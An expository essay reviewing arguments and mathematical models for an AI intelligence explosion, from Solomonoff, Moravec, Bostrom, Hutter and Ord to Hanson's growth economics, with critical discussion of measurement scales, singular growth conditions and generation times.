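Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) argue in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* that an artificial general intelligence able to understand its own design is an absolute prerequisite for an explosion. In their account, the explosion begins when a sufficiently qualified AI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". Until then, growth is only ordinary, because progress still depends on how fast and how deeply people can think.

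They define the explosion as a rise from human level to 100 or 1,000 times human level. At 1,000 times, an AI scientist could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. A day at that speed contains a little under three years of thought, so this estimate is slightly optimistic. They would accept even a rise that took a century as an explosion of sorts, and they consider a precise measure of intelligence unnecessary.

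Most of their article answers a list of possible bottlenecks that Sandberg had posted to a mailing list. They expected governments and companies to invest heavily once a powerful system existed, and investment has increased after systems became more capable.

Their answer on slow experiments is weaker. They write that laboratories complain that scientists are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. They conclude that the limit on experiments must be further off, because it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had reached both limits at once. But a laboratory with a budget would reach both without any coincidence, because it buys more staff or more equipment, whichever helps more, until an extra dollar does about equally well on either. In AI research the equipment is mostly compute, which companies buy just as they hire staff.

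Chalmers and Bostrom usually answer objections about software by appealing to hardware speed. Neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond, and electronic components are much faster. An AI that never improved its own software could therefore still become a thousand times faster on better hardware, which they would count as an intelligence explosion. This argument works for an AI that starts at the speed of a brain, but language models already run on some of the fastest chips available, so they have no obvious route to a thousandfold speedup.

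### Hutter on speed and the maximum of intelligence

Marcus Hutter, who devised the theoretical agent AIXI, did not think greater speed was enough for an intelligence explosion. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a virtual world whose inhabitants are software. If faster computers speed up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. Outsiders see the inhabitants think faster and faster until nobody can follow them. Outsiders might eventually see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. Perhaps nobody would observe an intelligence explosion, even though there would be a speed explosion.

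The result is different if the inhabitants speed up and their surroundings do not. They have more time to think between events and should make better decisions. But they receive less new information per hour of thought, and there may be a limit to what anyone can do with a given amount of information. An AI researcher that thinks a thousand times faster than a person is in this position if it still has to wait weeks for a training run.

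Chalmers replied that some processes would probably remain slow, so the inhabitants would have something to compare themselves with. He agreed that speed and intelligence are hard to distinguish, and suggested separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms, then stipulating which count as gains in intelligence. The practical question is what a faster system can accomplish.

Hutter also asked whether intelligence has a maximum. In noughts and crosses it clearly does, since nobody can improve on perfect play. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but it takes too much computation to carry out, so players can only get closer to it. Hutter and Shane Legg had defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and had turned this into a score between 0 and 1. AIXI has the highest possible score, but it is uncomputable, so real systems can approach its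 score but never reach it. Taken at face value, this upper limit makes an infinite rise in intelligence impossible.

But Hutter noticed that changing the scale can change this conclusion. Suppose a chess program's intelligence I rises steadily and reaches the maximum of 1 at a certain date. There is no explosion on this scale, but if we measure intelligence as 1/(1 − I) instead, the same program's score goes to infinity on that date.

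The same kind of rescaling works on Chalmers's shrinking series. Successive gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points bring the total to 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, which approaches 20. Dividing 20 by the distance still to go gives 2, 4, 8 and 16. On this new scale, the same machines' scores double every generation instead of levelling off.

Hutter found the original scale more natural, because a program at 0.501 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at 0.5. But he suggested that in a society of nearly perfect agents, a tiny advantage might decide who survives, much as a fraction of a second decides a race. Both scales are valid, and which one matters depends on the effects of the differences in intelligence.

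He doubted that people are near the maximum but couldn't rule it out. He also thought an explosion with a fixed amount of computing power was implausible even if algorithms improved, though he gave little argument for this.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sums up the speed of an intelligence explosion in one formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

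*Optimisation power* is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of this effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If I stands for the system's intelligence, the formula gives the following results.

| Optimisation power | Recalcitrance | Growth of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | Linear |
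| Constant | Falls in proportion to 1/I | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion to I | Constant | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion to I | Falls in proportion to 1/I | Infinite by a finite date |
| Rises in proportion to I | Rises in proportion to I | Linear |
| Rises in proportion to I | Rises in proportion to I² | Slower than linear |

The formula therefore allows almost any kind of growth. In Bostrom's most dramatic example, which Thorstad discusses, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow from the equation

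dI/dt = k × I × (1 + I), with k = (ln 2)/18 per month

The calculation starts at I = 1, when the system contributes as much effort as all the people working on it. In the brackets, the 1 is the people's constant effort and the I is the system's own. The I outside the brackets comes from recalcitrance falling as 1/I. The people alone would have doubled the system's intelligence every 18 months, but with the system's help, its intelligence becomes infinite in that time.

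The mathematics is correct, but the formula is true by definition, since recalcitrance is effort divided by progress. If a system gains 10 units of intelligence in a year from 100 units of effort, its recalcitrance is 10, but if someone rates the same effort at 1,000 units, it is 100. *Superintelligence* gives no independent way to determine which figure is right. A forum post, *What is optimization power, formally?*, objects that Bostrom comes closest to defining optimisation power when he relates it to the rate of change and recalcitrance, which is circular. One could count researchers and their hours, but weighting them by quality brings back the problem of measuring intelligence.

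The predictions come from extra assumptions about how effort and recalcitrance will change. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low for five reasons. Developers might simplify a simulated brain once the first one worked, feed a system the entire Library of Congress, or run it on more hardware. They might also be missing only one clever idea, or a system might suddenly become good enough at general reasoning to improve itself. Thorstad accepts that the first three could bring quick gains but sees no reason to think the gains would last. He considers the other two to be restatements of the hope for an explosion.

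*Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, a LessWrong discussion of the chapter, similarly objects that unused hardware and unread text can each produce only a one-off jump, and that developers would probably have used them up by the time AI reached human level. This seems to have happened with text. Language models now train on trillions of words, and the gains arrived over several years rather than all at once. The discussion concludes that the case for a fast takeoff must rest on a huge increase in optimisation power. AI systems that do research could supply one, but the formula doesn't determine how much effort a given system counts for.

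Bostrom uses history to support his claim that recalcitrance falls. He imagines a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months with roughly constant effort, a rate he considered about in line with Moore's law and software advances. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant, because research became far less productive. He also denies that doubling the hardware doubles the intelligence.

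### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad gives five general reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow fast enough for long enough. One is that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. This is a fair objection to a prediction of infinite intelligence in 18 months, but a much less convincing one to Loosemore and Goertzel's weaker claim that machines will do research a hundred or a thousand times faster than people, perhaps after a century.

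Another is that good ideas become harder to find. Many supporters of the explosion argument accept this and build it into their models, so the dispute is about how quickly ideas become harder to find and how quickly research effort grows in response.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth doesn't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. But a tenfold speed-up would still mean a decade of progress every year. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks such a speed-up could be dangerous even if the curve of progress kept its shape.

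Physical constraints could also stop an intelligence explosion. Chips overheat, chip factories cost billions, and transistors are only about ten atoms across. Chalmers's reply, that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, helps only if AI can get near those limits. Ord lists several lower ceilings that AI might hit first. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the best possible computer, the best possible neural network may be far from the best possible algorithm, and the training data may leave out important knowledge. But the list doesn't show that any of these ceilings is close to human level.

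The last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cited a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. He invited supporters of the intelligence explosion hypothesis to name a plausible measure of intelligence that rises exponentially, and wrote that nobody had.

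### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Performance in chess is linear only because people usually measure it in Elo ratings. Ord explains that these ratings are logarithms of a more basic quantity, the odds of winning. Each 400-point gain multiplies the odds by ten. The table, which leaves out draws, shows a program that gains 400 points at a time on an opponent who never improves.

| Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
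|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's progress is linear when measured in Elo, exponential when measured in odds, and slows almost to a stop when measured in games won. All three columns describe the same games, and nothing in chess makes one of them the true measure of skill. Thorstad's observation about Elo is accurate, but it can't establish that intelligence itself grows linearly.

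Ord separates this problem from the more familiar disagreement about what intelligence is. Most AI benchmarks measure how many tasks a system can do. The AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. A system could improve greatly by one definition and hardly at all by the other. But even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems, the ranking wouldn't determine whether the best is twice or a thousand times as intelligent as the next.

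The choice of definition can even determine whether an intelligence explosion is possible. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) proposes a formal measure on which, under its assumptions, no machine can design a more intelligent one. The informal argument is that a designer would know its creation's code and would also know that the creation's mathematical claims are true. In practice, companies know their models' code but do not know that all their models' output is true. The paper also allows that designers might escape the limit by collaborating, as AI developers do.

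Ord calls two measures *similar* if unlimited growth in either one implies unlimited growth in the other. Growth is singular if a quantity passes every finite level before a certain date. If growth is singular on one measure, it is also singular on any similar measure, such as the quantity's logarithm. But growth can be super-exponential on one measure and not on a similar one. The odds of winning, for example, could grow super-exponentially while their logarithm, the Elo rating, did not. Most accounts of an intelligence explosion call for super-exponential growth, so the choice of scale can affect whether growth counts as one.

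Dissimilar measures, too, can differ in whether they reach infinity. Engineers often use the *mean time between failures*, the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI makes mistakes on 10% of its tasks and this error rate falls by one percentage point a month. At first it completes an average of ten tasks per mistake. After five months it completes 20, and after nine months 100. After ten months it makes no mistakes, so the number of tasks per mistake is infinite. On a graph this looks like an explosion, but accuracy has risen steadily from 90% to 100%. The number of tasks per mistake is Hutter's 1/(1 − I), with accuracy as I.

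Ord compares this to a *coordinate singularity* in physics, an infinity that comes from how one measures something. For decades physicists were unsure whether the infinity at the edge of a black hole was real, until they showed that a change of coordinates removes it.

### Time horizons and capability indices

The problem affects one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the *time horizon* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Time horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. Thorstad said nobody had supplied a measure of this kind.

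Ord points out, though, that the time horizon behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures. Suppose a model has a constant chance of ruining a task in each hour's worth of work. If the chance is 10%, its time horizon is 6.6 hours. At 1% it is 69 hours, at 0.1% 693 hours, and at zero infinite. Under this assumption, a steadily doubling horizon means roughly that the error rate keeps halving. Fewer errors are valuable because long projects become possible only when errors are rare. But an infinite time horizon would mean only that the model never failed at a fairly narrow set of computer tasks. It might still be bad at learning from few examples or having original ideas, and another model might do much harder tasks with less computing power.

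In practice, the version that Ord discusses is also limited to tasks that take people up to 16 hours, and METR warns against using it to estimate longer horizons.

Capability indices, which combine many benchmarks into a single number, have the same problem, though it is less obvious. An index that averages percentage scores has to flatten out as it approaches 100, even if the models are improving as fast as ever. Other indices work more like Elo, estimating the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model from the results. On these, a straight line may correspond to exponential growth in the odds of success, so a steady rise is no evidence against compounding. An upward curve on a time-horizon graph is also not enough to establish an explosion.

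A sudden change of pace is more informative. If progress doubles in speed at a particular date, the graph bends at that date on any smooth scale, so people can dispute how steep each part is but not whether something changed.

### How the premises have fared

Loosemore and Goertzel were wrong that recursive self-improvement requires a machine that understands itself. Models now write much of the code at AI companies and have sped up the training of their successors, even though no person or model understands in detail what their weights do. In 2012 Chalmers had already rejected a similar claim from another critic, arguing that machine learning and artificial evolution might produce intelligence without complete self-knowledge. Access to its own training code, a weaker form of self-knowledge, is often enough for a model to suggest improvements. But Loosemore and Goertzel also claimed that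 growth would stay ordinary as long as people set the pace, and the success of partial automation does not refute this.

Chalmers's premise about extendible methods has held up well. He predicted that if people reached AI through machine learning, they could soon go further by improving the learning algorithm and extending the learning process. Companies have done both repeatedly with language models.

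The proportionality thesis is still open. Chalmers conceded that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some other, perhaps a logarithmic one. He proposed considering only scales that fit people's intuitive idea of intelligence. But intuition doesn't determine whether a rise from 90% to 99% accuracy is a gain of a tenth or, because the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, a tenfold improvement.

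Comparing times instead of levels avoids part of the problem. Suppose people alone would need twelve months to get from one model to a particular better one, and with AI's help they need six. The speed-up is then a factor of two on every scale, because rescaling changes the height of the points on a graph but not their dates. The question of proportionality becomes whether the help from each new model grows fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of the next step. That question has an answer, but finding it requires estimating how long people would have taken on their own, which gets harder as AI does more of the work.

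## Growth equations that reach infinity in finite time

Computing power per dollar is much easier to measure than intelligence, and by the 1980s it had been rising for decades. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff used that trend to turn the idea of an intelligence explosion into a pair of equations whose solution goes to infinity after a few years.

### Each doubling halves the next wait

When people design computers at a steady pace, speed doubles every few years. Now suppose AI does the design work and runs on the computers it designs. A doubling of computer speed then also doubles the speed of the designers, so the next doubling takes half as long. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord's 2026 paper, gives a simplified version in which the first doubling takes two years:

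2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The speed doubles infinitely many times before the four years are up. The demands on the designers become extreme after only ten doublings. Computers are then about a thousand times as fast, and the eleventh doubling, including design, manufacture and installation, has to take 17 hours.

The original model is more gradual, because people keep working and the machines join them over time. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used c for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is yearly spending on AI computers, as a fraction of what it would cost at starting prices to match the whole human community. The equations are

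dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c, with A = (ln 2)/4 per year

According to the first equation, money buys artificial researchers, and buys more of them as computers get cheaper. According to the second, a larger community makes computers cheaper faster. With people alone, c stays at 1 and computing power per dollar doubles every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = R + A × (c² − 1)/2

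Because of the c², the community grows to infinity in finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff called this the "infinity point" and calculated that it would come after 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. An exact solution gives times about a tenth of a year shorter. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 delays the infinity point by only about 17 years.

Most of the growth comes at the end. With R at 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double. It is ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9, about six weeks before the infinity point.

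Solomonoff wrote that infinities like this usually mean the equations are breaking down, but he thought a hundredfold increase very likely. He worried about the assumption that computing costs would keep falling. Past declines had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and he admitted that his confidence in those not yet discovered was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

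### Solomonoff's milestones after forty years

Solomonoff also listed seven milestones, from A to G. Milestone A was the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting, which had already happened. For most of the others, he gave the time from the previous milestone.

| Milestone | Solomonoff's estimate | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| B: a general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, more likely 2 to 25 | No generally accepted theory |
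| C: a machine that does useful work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B | AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Google's models in 2025 |
| D: a machine that reads almost any English text and can use what it reads | 5 to 10 years after B | Language models did this by the early 2020s |
| E: problem solving near the human level in chosen fields | A few years after C and D | AI reached this level in programming and passed it in parts of mathematics |
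| F: the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E | Arguably reached in theoretical computer science, but not in the field as a whole |
| G: many times that capacity | About 11 years after F | Not reached |

The biggest surprise among Solomonoff's milestones is the general theory of problem solving (B). He considered it the most critical bottleneck and complained that commercial success was drawing graduate students away from it. Without such a theory, companies then built machines that could usefully work on improving themselves (C) and machines that could read and absorb almost any English text (D), and they got much of the way to near-human problem solving (E). Solomonoff was right that a machine would have to learn English, because programming in every shade of meaning would be too much work. But he imagined lessons that began with very simple sentences,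 as for a child, whereas language models learned from a huge amount of mixed text.

He also estimated dates from costs. Hardware with the power of a human brain cost perhaps $10 million in 1985. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $10,000 by 2025, and 10,000 machines, enough to match the community, would cost $100 million. The equations would start from that point, and spending $10 million a year would then lead to the infinity point in about 2036.

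The 2025 date looks good, though partly by luck. Solomonoff added in an afterthought that his hardware cost might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10, and that the size of machine needed to match the community might be too high by at least as much. The largest AI companies now spend well over $10 billion a year on computing, more than a thousand times his estimate. With R at 100 instead of 0.1, his equation reaches infinity about six months after the starting point, so the 2036 date no longer follows from it. If the machines of 2025 had been able to replace computer scientists, as the equation assumes, the infinity point would already have passed. They could do only part of the job, so the fact that it hasn't happened doesn't refute the equation.

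### How strong the feedback has to be

Solomonoff's result depends on how strongly better computers speed up research. The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to find out how weak this feedback could be and still produce infinite growth in finite time. He was formalising an idea from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay had popularised the term "technological singularity".

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used W for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = exp(W). If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, then dW/dt = 1 and V = exp(t). This is ordinary exponential growth, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the work, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = V. Since V = exp(W), it follows that

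dV/dt = V × dW/dt = V²

and the solution is

V = 1/(T − t)

which becomes infinite at time T. The speed doubles whenever half of the remaining time has passed, so this is a smooth version of the series 2 + 1 + ½ and so on. Moravec's most realistic case includes people working alongside the computers, which gives dV/dt = V × (1 + V). Apart from the units, this is the equation behind Bostrom's later example of an intelligence that becomes infinite in 18 months.

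The assumption that V = exp(W) makes sense if innovations are independent. Together, an algorithm that halves the work, a processor design that gets twice the computation from the same circuits and a process that fits twice the circuits on a chip make a computer eight times as fast. Moravec called the assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and a larger stock of knowledge takes longer to search. But weaker assumptions also led to infinity in finite time. One was V = W², which would hold if the speed of each computer and the number of computers were both proportional to knowledge. With V = W, growth was only exponential.

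Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) reduces this growth to the equation dx/dt = xʳ, in which any exponent r above 1 makes x infinite in finite time. It also gives an intermediate case, dx/dt = x × (1 + ln x), which outgrows every exponential but never becomes infinite.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred *double-exponential growth*, in which the logarithm of a quantity grows exponentially. His equation for a quantity A was dA/dt = k × A × log A. A could go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million, in equal periods. Sandberg quotes Kurzweil's argument that the value of a network is the number of its users multiplied by its value to each user, which Kurzweil thought grows with the logarithm of the number of users. Kurzweil also objected to true infinities because the world is finite, but a double exponential soon passes any physical limit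 too, so this is a poor reason to prefer it.

The table compares these equations for a quantity A that starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year.

| Growth equation | Years to grow tenfold | Years to grow a millionfold | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = A | 2.3 | 13.8 | Never |
| dA/dt = A^1.01 | 2.3 | 12.9 | 100 |
| dA/dt = A^1.1 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 10 |
| dA/dt = A × (1 + ln A) | 1.2 | 2.7 | Never |
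| dA/dt = A² | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 |

As Sandberg concluded, even small increasing returns, meaning an exponent slightly above 1, tend to produce radical growth, but only eventually. With an exponent of 1.01, growing a millionfold takes only about 7% less time than with plain exponential growth, and the curve takes a century to reach infinity. By then, a plain exponential would have multiplied the starting value by more than 10⁴³, so physical limits would have stopped either process long before. The double exponential never becomes infinite, yet it grows a millionfold almost three times as fast as the curve with an exponent of 1.1. Whether an equation reaches infinity in finite time is therefore a poor guide to how fast it grows over any range that matters.

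Sandberg defended such equations against economists who rejected them altogether. Two of these economists had required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time, and concluded that it must grow exactly exponentially. Sandberg reasonably replied that a model doesn't have to hold forever. Theories of gravity also contain infinities, which physicists treat as marking the limits of the theory. The models Sandberg had collected described economies, populations and technology, and he found a "notable lack" of models of how an intelligence explosion itself could occur.

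### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The date given by one well-known equation of this type has now passed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula in *Science* that predicted the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Shendruk (2026) explains in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026.* that they had fitted it to 24 historical population estimates. In 1960 the population was doubling about every 30 years. The formula implied that the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by late 2025.

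Shendruk finds that the formula stayed accurate until the 1990s, while Sandberg writes that the population had stopped fitting such curves by about 1970. Both can be true, because the growth rate fell first and the total took longer to depart from the curve.

The exact date was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to bring the population under control before it became infinite.

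The usual explanation for the long acceleration is a feedback loop much like Solomonoff's. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, which in turn fed more people. The loop broke because richer societies started having fewer children, so better technology no longer led to faster population growth. The earlier figures didn't show when that change would happen. An AI feedback loop doesn't depend on birth rates, but it also needs every link to keep working, and a good fit to past data can't guarantee that.

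### The condition for singular growth

Moravec found the boundary between finite and infinite by trying one equation after another. Ord gives the general rule. Suppose capability A grows according to

dA/dt = f(A)

where f can be any function that stays positive. When A is growing at the rate f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times all the way from the starting level A₀ gives the time needed to reach infinity:

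t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, growth is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity at time t*. If f(A) = A², the integral is 1/A₀, which is finite. If f(A) = A, the time needed to reach a given level grows with the logarithm of that level, so A never reaches infinity. If f(A) = A × log A, the time grows with the logarithm of the logarithm, which is extremely slow but still has no limit. Raising the logarithm in f(A) to any power above 1, even 1.01, makes the integral finite.

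Super-exponential growth requires only that f(A)/A, the relative growth rate, eventually rises above every fixed level, which is a weaker condition than the one for reaching infinity in finite time. Economists usually assume that f is a power of A, in which case the two conditions are equivalent, because every power above 1 satisfies both. Kurzweil's equation satisfies only the weaker one. Ord thinks it could describe AI research if A stood for the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the community grew, though he considers the range of equations that satisfy only the weaker condition narrow.

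The integral runs to infinity, so it depends on how f behaves at levels that nobody has observed. Without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth. Suppose a capability measure A grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows roughly as exp(0.05t²), with t in months, and is finite at every date, even though the first three months look like a curve heading for infinity.

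### Why every round has to get shorter

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice a better AI system has to exist before it can help build its successor. Ord therefore models improvement in rounds:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

With f(A) = A² and a starting value of 1, capability after successive rounds is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each round takes a year, capability grows very fast but is finite at any given date, because only finitely many rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. The continuous version of the same equation, with the same starting value, reaches infinity after one year, when the discrete version has just finished its first round.

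With a fixed generation time, then, growth can't be singular, however large the improvements are. The same is true if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum. Ord's theorem covers the general case. Write Tₙ for the time that round n takes. Growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite
- capability Aₙ eventually passes every finite level as n increases

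If the durations of the rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, so capability is still finite then. If capability has an upper limit, even infinitely many rounds can't take it past that limit. If the durations have a finite sum and capability has no upper limit, all the rounds are over by a finite date, and capability has passed every finite level by then.

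Growth reaches infinity in finite time only if capability grows without limit and the generation times add up to a finite total. Generation times can approach zero without meeting the second condition. If the rounds take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time has no limit, so growth isn't singular however much capability increases in each round. If they take 1 year, then ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the total is two years, and adding one unit of capability per round is enough to reach infinity in that time. Solomonoff's argument in its simplified form meets both conditions, so the theorem doesn't refute it. The theorem does show that the infinity comes from the shrinking generation times, which shrink only if everything in the loop speeds up along with the computers.

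Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the series above, capability goes from 1,806 to 3,263,442 in the fifth round, which is almost 11 doublings. If that round takes a year, the doubling time is about a month, but the generation time is still a year. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero indicates that growth is faster than exponential, but not that it reaches infinity in finite time.

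As with the exponents, the boundary matters less in practice than in theory. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds 1/n to capability. This growth counts as singular, but gaining 100 units of capability takes around 10⁴³ rounds, and the last takes less than 10⁻⁴³ times as long as the first.

### Growth when rounds have a minimum length

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The table shows the effect of a minimum generation time. In its example, capability doubles in every round, and the first round takes a year. Each later round takes half as long as the one before until rounds reach the minimum length.

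| Minimum generation time | Capability after 2 years | Capability after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (no speed-up) | 4 times the start | 8 times |
| 6 months | 8 times | 32 times |
| 1.5 months | 32 times | 8,192 times |
| None | Infinite | – |

Any minimum doubling time keeps growth from reaching infinity in finite time, but a minimum of six weeks allows much faster growth than a minimum of six months. Ruling out infinite growth therefore doesn't show that growth will be slow.

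Ord describes four phases that he finds plausible. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. Then AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement takes less time, and growth is super-exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches some ceiling. The equations that reach infinity might describe the second phase well but not the later ones.

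This picture assumes that each round multiplies capability by about the same factor. If the gains shrink, the later exponential phase may never appear. If each round adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear once the rounds reach their minimum length. Ord's paper is theoretical and contains no measurements of generation times. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report them, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows.

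### Power limits and a proposed test

Energy, like generation time, is a physical constraint on growth. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) limits growth by the rate at which a data centre can process information, given its electricity, cooling, memory and connections. The ultimate limit on this rate comes from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. At 27 °C this minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, far less than real chips use per bit. A one-gigawatt data centre could therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

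With I for capability, their inequality is

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t)

Here φ is the rate of processing, which physics limits, and Φ(I) is how much capability a system at level I gains from a given amount of processing. A limit on φ rules out singular growth if the integral of 1/Φ up to infinity is infinite, which is Ord's condition applied to Φ. If the capability gained per bit rises fast enough as systems improve, the inequality permits singular growth even with a fixed power supply. Whether a limit on electricity rules out singular growth therefore depends on how returns change as capability rises.

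That result uses standard mathematics and is sound, but much of the rest of the paper is unreliable. Jafari and colleagues fit no data and leave out many proofs, including the one for the version of the result where improvement happens in rounds. One of their upper bounds on the time to infinity is negative when capability starts below a certain threshold. In a case study, they conclude that capability stays finite if returns are linear, even though the resources that drive it become infinite by a fixed date. A counterexample is dI/dt = I/(T − t), where returns are linear and I still becomes infinite at T.

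They also propose a practical test in which operators estimate the exponent p in dI/dt = a × Iᵖ, which measures how steeply the rate of improvement rises with capability. If the data didn't show that p was above 1, and growth stayed within the physical limits, the operators would certify that the growth wasn't singular. But noise in the data can easily hide an exponent above 1.

The test also depends on where the capability scale begins. Jafari and colleagues wrongly state that adding a constant to every score leaves the exponent unchanged. Exponential growth has an exponent of 1, but adding 100 to every score makes the measured exponent 2 at the moment when the original score is 100. Their recommended benchmark scale also can't go to infinity, because it measures how close a system's errors have come to the lowest possible level and so has a maximum.

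### Chips, training runs and the work behind each doubling

Solomonoff's loop depends on new hardware, where generation times are especially hard to shorten. A new chip factory takes years to build and equip, and a faster designer doesn't make its concrete set faster. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, takes decades.

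Software loops are faster. Ord estimates that designing better training methods takes months and changing the scaffolding around a model takes seconds. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and probably run out of improvements soon if the rest stays the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own scaffolding over 80 rounds, but its language model never changed. Amazon's system for automated training did change a model, and its four rounds took several weeks. Rounds of that length are short enough for rapid progress, but their length is still far from zero.

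Solomonoff also assumed that each doubling takes the same amount of work, but Ord notes that sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more labour and capital. The effect on the time between doublings is easy to calculate in the simplified version, where each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Successive waits in years | Result |
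|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, … | Infinity after 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.125, … | Infinity after 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, … | Steady exponential growth |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, … | Slower and slower growth |

The model reaches infinity only if the work less than doubles each time. Solomonoff suspected that artificial researchers would have an advantage here, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas far better than people can by talking. In his afterthoughts he wrote that a machine with n times the processing capacity should do much more than n times as much science. Economists usually assume instead that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Their idea-production equation has one exponent for this effect and another for the rising difficulty of finding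 new ideas, and the balance between the two determines which row of the table applies.

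## Economic models of returns to research

Economists usually explain growth by how fast an economy's inputs, such as workers, machines and knowledge, can increase. In 1998 Robin Hanson used this method to work out how fast an economy would grow if computers could do people's jobs. Whether AI that does research can keep ahead of the research's rising difficulty is a separate question, which economists began to study quantitatively only much later.

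### Hanson's economy with machine workers

In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) announced on a mailing list that machines able to replace human workers could easily raise economic growth tenfold or more. He set out the model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Output depends on general technology, labour, ordinary computers and all other capital. It is a standard growth model, except that labour includes computers able to do a person's job as well as people. The number of people grows slowly whatever the economy does, but the economy can build these computers as fast as it can pay for them.

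He chose cautious numbers. A 1% increase in labour raises output by 0.25%, a 1% increase in computers by 0.02%, and a 1% increase in other capital by 0.5%. General technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and the price of computers halves every two years, which is a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. Steady growth is then

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year

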